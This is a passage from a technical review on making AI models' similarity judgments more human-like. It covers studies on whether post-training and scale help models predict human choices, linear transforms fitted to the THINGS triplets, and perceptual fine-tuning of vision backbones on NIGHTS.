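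### Predicting what people actually answered

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a different test and reached the opposite conclusion in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The experiments cover gambling choices, economic games, memory, moral dilemmas, reasoning and language. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything one participant saw and all of that participant's answers. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string such as "seaplane" was an English word and another if it wasn't.

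The researchers gave each model the transcripts and recorded the probability it assigned to each response the person made. They scored the model by its average *negative log-likelihood*, the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model, had the best score of all the models at 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the human response.

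Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues report the gap as an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values. It was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. All three are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

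The gap has grown over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models kept getting better at predicting people, so pretraining is still making these models more human-like by this measure, but post-training removes a growing share of the gain.

Post-training may make models overconfident, but that alone would not explain why they predict human choices worse than base models. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate when scored on their single best guess, which overconfidence alone would not change. For example, suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. A model that assigns the options 70% and 30% has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.61, while a model that assigns them 99% and 1% has 1.39. Both models favor A, so both would guess 70% of answers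 correctly.

The gap was widest in language experiments and reasoning problems. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human shortcuts and biases from text, and that reasoning training then replaces them with correct solutions. If so, the harm comes from the training objective rather than from further training itself. Their test of Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, supports this. Centaur predicted human responses better than its base model did on experiments outside its training data, with an effect size of 0.28.

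### Why the two studies disagree

Each study's method suits one kind of model. A transcript suits a base model, which continues text, whereas a direct question suits a model that has learned to answer questions. Prompting can also hide structure that a model has. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes images, uses a version of CLIP to process them. In Athreya and Malladi's 2026 tests, choices read directly from a small CLIP network's vectors agreed with people's on 50% of THINGS triplets. LLaVA-1.5, asked in words, agreed on 32%, which is no better than guessing.

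*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that the method matters. It tested 45 models on how well they predict the distribution of a group's answers, using 20 datasets of surveys, games and judgments. A score of 0 means a model does no better than giving every option the same probability, and 100 means it predicts the distribution perfectly. Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that came first in the study by Binz and colleagues, scored only 13, while its instruction-tuned version scored 28.

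The reversal probably has much to do with how Hu and colleagues obtained the predictions. For base models, they used the probability the model assigned to each answer option, as Binz and colleagues did for every model. For tuned models, they instead asked for written percentages, such as "Option A: 30%", because this consistently gave better predictions. A tuned model may therefore be able to estimate reasonably well what people would say, even if its own answer probabilities don't reflect that estimate.

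Results also depend on what the test asks a model to predict. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agree and hurt where opinions were divided. In their account, tuned models follow the task better but concentrate too much probability on a few answers. The human map in Studdiford and colleagues' study averages the choices of thousands of people, which removes most of their disagreement, so a model that always gives the most common answer is penalized little. Psych-201 scores individual responses, so the same model is penalized for every person who chose differently.

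The two results are therefore compatible. Instruction tuning makes it easier to get a human-like arrangement of concepts from a model by asking it, but it also makes the model's own choices less accurate predictors of what a particular person will do. Neither study compared a model's internal vectors before and after tuning, so neither can show whether tuning changed how the model arranges concepts internally.

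Brain-imaging studies compare models' internal vectors with brain activity, and they suggest that any change in the match from instruction tuning is modest. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare language models with recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. One of these studies found that instruction tuning improved the match by 6% on average, another also found a gain, and a third found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

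### Size and the brain

The review also covers several studies in which larger models matched brain activity better. One of them, by Richard Antonello and colleagues, found that the match improved with the logarithm of model size. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, argue that much of this improvement is a statistical artifact.

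These studies usually fit a regression that predicts the brain's response to a word or sentence from the model's vector for it. Larger models have longer vectors, which give the regression more inputs. In the models that Lin and colleagues tested, the vectors range from 512 numbers to 9,216, the latter in a model with 66 billion parameters. Even in a network with random weights, these numbers mix information about the words and their order, so a longer vector is more likely to contain some that track the human data.

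Lin and colleagues first reproduced the usual finding that larger models predict human data better. Among 25 trained models, this held on three of five datasets, which covered reading times and fMRI. They then compared each trained model in the Pythia family with its untrained starting point, which the developers had also released. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained models also predicted the human data better than smaller ones.

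The difference between the twins, which measures what training contributes, shrank as models grew. Lin and colleagues ran 20 tests, on five datasets at four depths in the network. The decline was significant in 14 tests, and the other six showed a nonsignificant decline. On three datasets, the difference reached zero at a few billion parameters.

This shows that a rising brain score is weak evidence that scale makes representations more human-like. It does not show that large models become less human-like inside, because the trained models generally still predicted the human data better as they grew, and a large random network may supply some of the same information that a small network has to learn. Lin and colleagues point to a different control by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, who picked the same number of units from every model and found that the match neither rose nor fell with size.

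The THINGS comparison by Studdiford and colleagues avoids this problem because every model's map has 30 dimensions and Procrustes alignment can't give extra weight to the useful ones. Something else must therefore explain the advantage of wider models in that study.

SimBench gives clearer evidence that scale helps. Within the model families that Hu and colleagues could compare, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of parameter count. Extra reasoning before answering didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, scored 40.8 without it and 39.5 with it. However, predicting how survey answers are distributed depends heavily on knowledge about people, which a model can acquire without organizing concepts as people do.

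### Commercial multimodal models

The leading commercial models take images as well as text, so researchers can give them the same picture triplets as people. Their makers rarely disclose parameter counts or allow access to internal vectors, which leaves prompting as the only method. The 2025 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini models on Levels, showing three images in sequence and asking which was least similar to the others:

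| Triplets | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DINOv2 (ViT-B) | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 55.0% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 58.8% | 61.3% | 57.7% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 89.2% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees with the majority on coarse triplets about as often as one participant agrees with the others, but it falls almost five points short of human agreement on fine distinctions. It beats DINOv2, a mid-sized vision backbone trained without labels or text, by only about four points on each test. Vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned toward human judgments reached 66% to 69% on coarse triplets, so deliberate alignment was still useful even when compared with a very large general-purpose model. The six-point gain from Flash to Pro on coarse triplets can't be attributed to size, because the two models also differ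 in generation and training.

Athreya and Malladi tested newer models, though on 500 THINGS triplets rather than Levels. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 56.2%. GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model in its line, scored 54.6%, a difference within the margin of error of about four points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 50.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 48.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47.6%, both slightly below the small CLIP network. These scores are not comparable with the 2022 scores for vision models, because ResNet-50 scored 43% here instead of about 51%.

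Newer versions of GPT-5 were not reliably more human-like. GPT-5 scored 53.1%, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored between 39% and 46%, before scores recovered with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 did no better than always naming the same position, which would have scored 39%, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored 53.8%. How long each model reasoned before answering might account for some of these swings, but Athreya and Malladi did not vary it. In a test using only words, Studdiford and colleagues also found GPT-5.4 less aligned than some open models with at most 42 billion parameters, so its low score is not just a problem with pictures.

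## Linear transforms fitted after training

Neither size nor post-training reliably makes a model's similarities human-like, but researchers can add human structure to a trained network without changing its weights. They freeze the backbone, compute its vectors for images that people have judged, and fit a *linear transform*, a matrix that turns each vector into a new one. Halving the texture axis in the cat, lizard and fern example was a transform of this kind. On the THINGS triplets, such a matrix can raise a network's agreement with people by 13 points, while the decade of progress from AlexNet to ViT-G/14 raised it by about three. Depending on how researchers fit the matrix, it can ruin the network's usefulness for other tasks or slightly improve it.

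### From rescaled axes to a full matrix

An early version, by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, gave every axis of the representation its own weight. They collected 428,400 ratings of how similar two photographs were, in six sets of 120 images: animals, cars, fruit, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. They then modeled the similarity of images x and y as

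s(x, y) = w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + … + wₚxₚyₚ

and fitted the weights w to the ratings by regression. For VGG, the network that matched people best, the explained variance in the animal ratings rose from 58% to 84%, or to 74% on photographs that the regression had not seen.

Weights fitted to one kind of image transferred badly to others. Those fitted to the animal ratings explained only 2% of the variance in the furniture ratings. When Peterson and colleagues fitted weights to five sets together, the weights explained between 53% and 63% of the variance in the sixth. A useful transform therefore needs judgments about many kinds of image, which the THINGS dataset later supplied.

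In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) objected that the axes are arbitrary. A classifier's output layer can undo any rotation of the representation, so training does not tie an individual axis to a meaning such as "animacy". So there is little reason to expect that stretching those axes is the right correction. They instead fitted a full matrix, which can also mix axes, to 112,784 judgments about which of two bird photographs was more like a third.

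The raw VGG vectors predicted 67.8% of these choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The method of Peterson and colleagues reached 78.0%, and the best full matrix reached 90.3%, although accuracy was lower on photographs left out of the fitting. The best version also allowed the similarity of A to B to differ from that of B to A, as it can in human judgments. People may find North Korea more like China than China like North Korea, for example. But the distance between two points in a space is the same in both directions, so this version predicts choices without giving the images new vectors that other tasks could use. Later work on THINGS returned to symmetric similarity.

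### Fitting the matrix to human choices

Let xᵢ be the frozen backbone's vector for image i, with p numbers. The transform replaces it with

zᵢ = W xᵢ + b

where W is a matrix with p rows and p columns, and b, the *bias*, shifts all vectors by the same amount. With p = 768, W has 589,824 entries. The similarity of two images is now the dot product of their new vectors, S(i, j) = zᵢ · zⱼ, and the softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities, as before. If a person's choice in triplet s leaves the pair {aₛ, bₛ} as the most similar, the loss over n triplets is the average negative log-likelihood:

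L_global = −(1/n) Σₛ log p(aₛ, bₛ)

Without a transform, the example network assigns a probability of 36% to the human answer, which pairs the cat with the lizard, and the loss is 1.02. Suppose the transform is W = diag(2, 1) with no bias, which doubles the animacy axis and leaves the texture axis unchanged. The vectors become (2, 0) for the cat, (1.2, 0.8) for the lizard and (0, 1) for the fern. The cosines become 0.83 for cat and lizard and 0.55 for lizard and fern, the same as when the texture axis was halved, so the network now picks the fern as the odd one out. The dot products are 2.4 for cat and lizard, 0.8 for lizard and fern, and 0 for cat and fern. The probability of the human answer rises to 77%, and the loss falls to 0.26.

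Part of that drop comes from scale alone. Dot products have no upper limit, so scaling up W acts like lowering the temperature.

A matrix with more than half a million entries can easily overfit judgments about 1,854 images. In their 2022 comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects into two groups and tested each matrix only on triplets of objects it had not been fitted to. They also added a penalty on the squared entries of W:

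minimize L_global + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) add a bias and call this the *naive transform*. The penalty pulls every entry toward zero, including entries that carry information the triplets don't test. If an axis does not help predict people's choices, shrinking it toward zero minimizes the loss.

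### Keeping what the judgments do not cover

The *global transform* has the same loss but a different penalty. It pulls W toward a multiple of the identity matrix I, which would leave all cosines unchanged:

minimize L_global + λ min_γ ‖W − γI‖²

The scale γ is a free parameter. The off-diagonal entries of W contribute their squares to the penalty whatever γ is, and the diagonal entries contribute Σₖ (Wₖₖ − γ)², which is smallest when γ is their average. The penalty is therefore zero if W only lengthens all vectors by the same factor, and positive if W mixes axes or stretches some more than others.

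The difference is visible in the example if the texture axis shrinks to 0.1:

| W | Probability of the human answer | L_global | Naive penalty ‖W‖² | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 36% | 1.02 | 2.00 | 0 |
| diag(2, 1) | 77% | 0.26 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| diag(2, 0.1) | 85% | 0.17 | 4.01 | 1.81 |

Flattening texture slightly improves the fit to this triplet and also lowers the naive penalty. With λ = 0.1, the naive objective is 0.76 for diag(2, 1) and 0.57 for diag(2, 0.1), so fitting would flatten the texture axis. The global objective is 0.31 for the first transform and 0.35 for the second, so fitting would keep the axis.

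Muttenthaler and colleagues then added a term that protects each image's neighbors, which gives the *gLocal transform* (for global and local). It uses the vectors of a large set of ordinary images, in this case all of ImageNet's training photographs, without any human judgments or labels. For each image i, a softmax over its original cosine similarities S* to all other images gives a distribution that concentrates on its nearest neighbors:

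q(i, j) = exp(S*(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(S*(i, k)/τ), with k ≠ i

The same formula applied to the cosines after the transform gives q′(i, j). The local loss is the cross-entropy between the two, averaged over all pairs of m images:

L_local = −[1/(m² − m)] Σᵢ Σⱼ q(i, j) log q′(i, j), with j ≠ i

It is lowest when every image keeps its old distribution of neighbors. The full objective is

minimize (1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ min_γ ‖W − γI‖²

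where α sets the balance between agreement with people and preservation. For the two CLIP models from OpenAI in the study, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 worked best. The researchers chose these values by the fit to held-out human choices, not by performance on the later tasks.

The two losses conflict in the three-image example, because the lizard's nearest neighbor is the fern and the human judgments are meant to change that. In a collection of more than a million photographs, however, the lizard has many closer neighbors, most of them other lizards. At τ = 0.1, an image with a cosine of 0.95 counts 4.5 times as much as the fern at 0.8, and there may be hundreds of such images. The fern therefore has little effect on the local loss, and W can move the lizards toward the cats as a group.

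### Why an invertible map can still do damage

The matrix diag(2, 0.1) destroys no information, because its inverse, diag(0.5, 10), restores every original vector exactly. Any linear classifier on the original vectors also has an exact equivalent on the transformed ones. If the original classifier has weight v on the texture axis, the equivalent has weight 10v. With unlimited data and no restriction on the weights, the transform would therefore not change what a linear classifier could achieve.

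In practice, when there are only a few labeled examples, researchers normally penalize large weights to keep the classifier from fitting noise. Under a squared penalty, a weight ten times as large incurs a hundred times the penalty, so the classifier will make little use of texture. Reducing the penalty would not solve the problem, because it would also let the classifier fit noise along the other axes.

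Nearest-neighbor methods have no weights that could compensate for the transform. Suppose the task is to separate green lizards from brown ones. The example lizard is at (0.6, 0.8), a second green lizard is at (0.7, 0.8), and a brown one is at (0.6, 0.3). Before the transform, the first lizard is 0.1 from the other green one and 0.5 from the brown one. After the transform, those distances are 0.2 and 0.05, so the brown lizard becomes the nearest neighbor.

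Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this distinction a general form. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text. They instead fix a family V of predictors that the observer may use. If H_V(Y) is the lowest expected negative log-likelihood that V can reach for a label Y without seeing the input, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can reach after seeing input X, then the usable information is

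I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains all linear predictors, an invertible linear map leaves this quantity unchanged. But one of the families that Xu and colleagues analyze contains only linear predictors whose weights have a combined norm of at most 1. A predictor that needed a weight of 1 on texture belongs to this family before the transform, but the equivalent predictor after the transform needs a weight of 10 and is excluded.

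Linearly transforming the training data can also change how well a network generalizes. Wadia and Duckworth (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, studied whitening, a linear map that removes correlations and gives every direction equal variance. They proved that a model whose first layer is fully connected can generalize only from the dot products between examples. Whitening erases much of the information in these dot products, and in their experiments it reduced or prevented generalization. A human-alignment transform also changes these dot products. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular measures of representational similarity equal the average agreement between linear readouts. The measures differ in how they penalize the readouts' weights.

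A transform can help for the same reason. Stretching the animacy axis makes "animal" easy to learn from a few examples, but makes whatever the other axes encode harder to learn. Whether the stretch is worthwhile depends on which distinctions the later task requires.

### Gains and costs for CLIP

The clearest numbers come from CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on WIT, OpenAI's own dataset of captioned images. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted both transforms to THINGS choices only, then tested them on held-out THINGS objects, three other sets of human judgments and two kinds of practical task:

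| Test | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, odd-one-out accuracy | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Arrangements of 144 images, RSA | 0.355 | 0.638 | 0.637 |
| Arrangements of 118 images, RSA | 0.363 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Ratings by Peterson and colleagues, RSA | 0.260 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Classification from 5 examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |
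| Images that keep their nearest neighbor | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |

The two transforms match human judgments almost equally well, but the naive one lowers few-shot accuracy by 20 points while the gLocal one raises it by two. The large loss therefore comes from how the naive transform handles the aspects of the representation that the judgments don't constrain, not from human alignment itself.

Both transforms also raised agreement with other people's judgments of other images, so they probably did not just learn quirks of the odd-one-out task or the THINGS photographs. However, all of these tests mostly measure broad categories, and none shows how the transforms affect similarity in pose or color, which NIGHTS measures.

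The few-shot figure averages six image-classification tests. For each one, the researchers fitted a penalized linear classifier to five images per class. In anomaly detection, the system sees images of one normal class, such as cats, and must flag images of anything else. It scores a new image by its average cosine distance from the five nearest normal images. The anomaly-detection percentage is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50%.

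The naive transform also improved anomaly detection, even though it had moved most images away from their nearest neighbors. One likely reason is that most anomalies in these tests belong to a different broad category from the normal class, and the naive transform separates broad categories well. But it did not help every model. It lowered the anomaly detection score from 94.79% to 93.09% for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public set of two billion captioned images.

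The naive transform can nearly erase fine distinctions between individual THINGS images. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between an otter and a warthog was 0.305 in the original CLIP space, 0.006 after the naive transform, and 0.382 after gLocal. Both transforms moved a cat far away from a traffic light. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the naive space seems to discard everything about an image except its meaning, while the original and gLocal spaces remain sensitive to pose, color and the number of objects.

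The changes in global structure are concentrated in a few directions. The gLocal representation resembled the naive one when the researchers kept only the ten directions along which the vectors vary most, and resembled the original more when they kept only the other 758. Food and drink moved closer together, and animals moved away from plants less than from any other category.

Most of this model's improvement comes from shrinking W toward the identity instead of toward zero, and the local loss adds little. The global transform, which differs from the naive one only in this penalty, preserved the nearest neighbor for 73.7% of images. It scored 69.92% on few-shot classification and 95.49% on anomaly detection, about the same as gLocal, which adds the local loss. The local loss helped somewhat more in other networks, but it lowered both scores for ResNet-50.

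### Where the benefit comes from and where it fails

The gLocal objective has other parts besides human judgments, and the improvement might have come from one of those. To check, the researchers replaced each person's odd one out with one of the other two images, picked at random, and refitted the transform with the same settings. For every CLIP model, the refitted transform performed slightly worse than the untransformed vectors and substantially worse than the real gLocal transform. Dropping the human choices by setting α to 1 did not improve performance on the later tasks either.

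These controls show that the content of the judgments matters, but not that the judgments have to come from people. Many of the improvements are on tasks about broad categories, and a transform fitted to a dictionary's hierarchy of animals, plants and tools might also have produced some of these gains. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test this.

The gains were largest where a system had to generalize across a broad category. Entity-13 groups ImageNet classes into 13 such categories and tests on subclasses absent from the five training examples. The gLocal transform raised accuracy on this test from 65.34% to 71.94%. In a similar anomaly test, the system is given three kinds of object from a broad class and must accept two unseen kinds as normal. The score on that test rose from 73.69% to 87.11%. On a test of textures, such as "striped" or "dotted", classification improved by only 0.4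 points.

For the CLIP models trained on LAION data, performance on the most fine-grained tasks got slightly worse. The LAION-2B model fell from 79.01% to 78.48% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and from 69.49% to 68.44% on textures. These losses fit the argument about usable information, because the tasks depend on distinctions that people's broad judgments do not cover.

Networks trained only on ImageNet did considerably worse. ResNet-50 gained ten points on Entity-13, whose categories come from ImageNet itself, but lost about three points each on CIFAR-100, textures and scenes. AlexNet lost seven points on scenes. Anomaly detection performance fell for nearly all of these models. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet-50 dropped from 94.74% to 89.74%. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that ImageNet representations may lack the concepts people use to organize objects, in which case reweighting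 would have no useful features to amplify.

The benefit was also greatest when there were few labeled examples, as one would expect of an inductive bias. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, two of the four CLIP models did better with the transform once they had more than five examples per class, and the other two showed no significant difference.

Fitting a transform takes much less compute than training a backbone. Fitting all the transforms in the study, including the search over settings, took about 400 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Applying a fitted transform adds one matrix multiplication per image. Collecting the 4.7 million human choices takes more resources than the fitting, but researchers can reuse them for any number of backbones.

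### What a good fit shows about the backbone

The linear transform W can only stretch, shrink and mix directions that the representation already has. When W predicts people's choices about images it was not fitted to, the backbone must already encode what those choices depend on in a linearly readable form. CLIP therefore seems to encode a good deal about how people organize objects, even though its raw cosine similarities agree with people less often than AlexNet's do. Judgments about fewer than 2,000 images were enough to fit a transform that recovers this information.

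The backbones encode some human concepts better than others. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues used linear regression to predict 45 dimensions of VICE from the networks' representations. VICE is a model of human judgments that learns a vector for each THINGS image directly from people's choices. For most networks, the regression explained more than 70% of the variance in the most important dimensions, but the fit declined as the dimensions became less important. The food and animal dimensions were easy to predict, while those for sports equipment and royal objects were harder, especially from ImageNet models.

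VICE reaches 64% on THINGS, about three points more than the best transformed backbones in that study. It represents each object with a fixed vector and does not use the pictures, so it cannot handle new images or replace a vision model. But its score shows that fixed vectors can capture more of people's choices than those backbones did.

Two limits of linear maps may explain part of the difference. If a backbone gives a live lizard and a rubber one the same vector, multiplying by W still gives both the same result. And because the same W applies to every vector, it cannot apply one rule to animals and another to tools. Changing the backbone's own weights avoids both limits. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used a transform that also reflects human uncertainty as a teacher to retrain whole networks, which often agreed with people substantially more than linearly transformed ones did. W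 is also fitted to one set of backbone weights, so later training of the backbone can make it obsolete.

A high score after the transform is weak evidence that the backbone itself is organized like human perception. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision networks, each with a matrix fitted to THINGS. In each test, one network generated artificial "human" choices with realistic noise. They then refitted all 20 matrices from scratch to see whether the network that had generated the choices would predict them best.

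The procedure identified the right network less than 20% of the time with thousands of triplets, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Limiting every network to its 500 main directions, so that all matrices had the same number of entries, did not help. The errors were systematic, and the procedure repeatedly picked one CLIP network for choices that other networks had produced. Networks whose geometry had changed most in the original fitting were the hardest to identify, because the matrix had replaced much of what distinguished them. On the real human data, no network was significantly better than all the others after a full transform.

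The true source was easier to identify with no transform or a more restricted one, but the networks then predicted human choices less well. Avitan and Golan conclude that researchers who pick the evaluation with the highest accuracy may lose the ability to tell models apart. For human alignment, the raw score better reflects how a backbone arranges objects by default, while the transformed score better reflects what a linear map can extract from it. A result such as "60% aligned" on THINGS is hard to interpret without knowing which score was used.

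### Letting similarity depend on context

Every transform described so far gives an image one fixed vector, although people's judgments change with what else they see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog looks like the odd one out because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. But people who also saw a deer chose the canoe as the odd one out, since the dog and the cart both involve animals.

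Their model begins with an ordinary transform and scales the result to length 1, giving a vector uᵢ for each image. It then computes similarity through a second matrix that depends on the context image c:

s(i, j | c) = uᵢᵀ A_c uⱼ, with A_c = B_cᵀ B_c

A single linear layer produces B_c from the backbone's vector for the context image. B_c has 16 or 32 rows, so it picks out a small number of directions that matter in this context. For example, A_c could stretch the animacy axis when the context is a deer and a vehicle axis when it is a boat. As in the global transform, penalties keep both W and A_c close to the identity.

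Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million triplets with context. They tested three backbones, each in its original form and in the version that the 2025 study had fine-tuned toward human judgments:

| Backbone | No transform | Fixed transform | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
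| SigLIP, fine-tuned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added about 7 to 10 points in every row, including those with backbones already fine-tuned on human judgments. A fixed transform added at most 2.5 points to the fine-tuned backbones, which suggests that fine-tuning had already provided most of the gain available from a single matrix.

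The way Born and colleagues built their triplets probably inflates the benefit of context. In the original experiment, people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers combined those two with one of the six rejected images, labeled the rejected image the odd one out, and used the query as the context. The correct answer is therefore always the image the person found less like the context than the other two, and nobody was asked whether the two chosen images resembled each other.

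A model can exploit this without any human-like shift of attention. If B_c copies the context vector into one row, the similarity of two images becomes the product of their similarities to the context, and the highest product usually belongs to the two images closest to it. The models without context do not receive the query, so they cannot use this shortcut. The study did not include a fairer baseline that picks the image least similar to the query. Asking people directly for the odd one out, with the same three images in different contexts, would measure the effect of context more cleanly.

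## Fine-tuning vision backbones on human similarity judgments

Perceptual fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights instead of adding a transform on top. It needs only thousands of judgments and a single graphics card. Backbones tuned this way get better at counting objects and finding matching items, but most get worse at classifying ordinary photographs.

### How the training works

Fu and colleagues used this method to build DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look. Older measures compare pixels or small patches, so they capture color and texture but miss differences in layout and pose. The NIGHTS judgments cover those differences. DreamSim is sensitive to color and layout but depends most on foreground objects and what they are, according to *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, an MIT thesis.

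A model that measures similarity well may not be a good backbone, so in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several backbones on NIGHTS and tested them on other tasks. Five were mid-sized vision transformers: DINO and DINOv2, trained without labels; CLIP and its open counterpart, OpenCLIP; and SynCLR, trained on generated images. The sixth, the ensemble, joins the vectors of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP.

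Each NIGHTS triplet has a reference image x and two variations, x₀ and x₁. The distance d between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The training minimizes a *hinge loss*:

loss = max(0, m − y [d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)])

Here y is 1 if people found x₁ closer to the reference and −1 if they found x₀ closer. The margin m is 0.05.

Suppose the reference is a lizard facing left. In x₀ a lizard of the same color faces right, and in x₁ a lizard of another color faces left. People choose x₁ as more similar, but the backbone puts x₀ at a distance of 0.20 and x₁ at 0.23. Subtracting x₁'s distance from x₀'s gives −0.03, so with a margin of 0.05 the loss is 0.08, and training pulls x₁ closer and pushes x₀ away. Once the distances reach, say, 0.24 for x₀ and 0.18 for x₁, the difference exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects the weights. The softmax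 loss used to train the linear transforms, by contrast, keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the human choice. A fixed margin suits NIGHTS because the votes on each triplet were unanimous, so there is no human uncertainty to reproduce.

Sundaram and colleagues did not update all the weights. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

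W′ = W + s B A

where s is a fixed scale. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 768 by 16 and A is 16 by 768, so training adjusts only 24,576 numbers, about 4% as many. In the DreamSim work, LoRA matched human judgments better than full fine-tuning did. The added matrices sit inside the network, with nonlinear steps between them, so LoRA avoids the limits of a single linear map on top.

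Sundaram and colleagues trained on 13,900 triplets for eight epochs with a batch size of 16, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out NIGHTS triplets.

Some tasks need information about parts of an image. A vision transformer produces a summary vector for the whole image and a vector for each patch, but a NIGHTS judgment applies to the whole image. For these tasks, Sundaram and colleagues averaged the patch vectors, appended the average to the summary vector, and applied the same loss to the result. Because the average depends on every patch, training adjusts all the patch vectors, even though the judgment doesn't show which part of the image it was based on.

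### Tasks that improve

Sundaram and colleagues then froze the tuned backbones and compared them with the originals:

| Task | Comparisons that improved | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (labeling every pixel) | 16 of 20 | DINO on ADE20K, overlap with the true regions | 0.342 | 0.391 |
| Depth estimation | 27 of 36 | DINO on SUN-RGBD, typical error | 4.900 | 4.788 |
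| Counting | 35 of 36 | DINOv2 on Clevr-Count, average error in objects | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Finding the same garment | 18 of 18 | CLIP on DeepFashion2, first result correct | 4.59% | 8.62% |

The results in the first two rows depend heavily on the backbone. DINO improved in all 10 segmentation comparisons and 17 of 18 depth comparisons, while the newer DINOv2 improved in only 6 of 10 for segmentation and 10 of 18 for depth. The depth results use six measures of the same predictions, so improvement in 27 of 36 depth comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks.

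Sundaram and colleagues note that DINOv2's pretraining data included several of the test datasets, and that tuning on other images may have made it less suited to them. All four declines in its segmentation performance were on such datasets. But its depth estimation improved on every measure for SUN-RGBD, which was also in the pretraining data, and got worse on three of six measures for a set of images that was not. Overlap with the pretraining data therefore can't explain the whole pattern. A stronger backbone may also have less to gain from tuning, but two backbones are too few to tell.

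To count the objects in an image, the system found the training images with the closest vectors and used their object counts. The improvement from tuning is clearest on Clevr-Count, which shows small numbers of simple rendered objects. The other two datasets have images with tens or hundreds of objects. On these, the tuned backbones were more accurate than the originals but still off by 41 to 53 objects on average, which is too inaccurate to be useful for counting.

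In DeepFashion2, a system must match a shopper's photograph of a garment to the right picture among 21,438 shop images. The two pictures usually differ in background, lighting and pose. The ensemble improved most, with its first result correct 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%.

Better retrieval can also make a second model more accurate. OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes images and text, can classify a picture from a few labeled examples in its prompt. Sundaram and colleagues used a backbone to find the three training images nearest to each new picture and used those as the examples. Examples retrieved with tuned backbones gave higher accuracy on house numbers, medical images of the eye, scenes from a 3D game, and the position of simple shapes. The result held for IDEFICS2, a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

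The counting benefit also appears in ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network rather than a transformer. The researchers lacked a LoRA implementation for it, so they trained a small network on top of the frozen backbone. Its typical error on Clevr-Count still fell from 2.05 to 1.63 objects.

### Tasks that get worse

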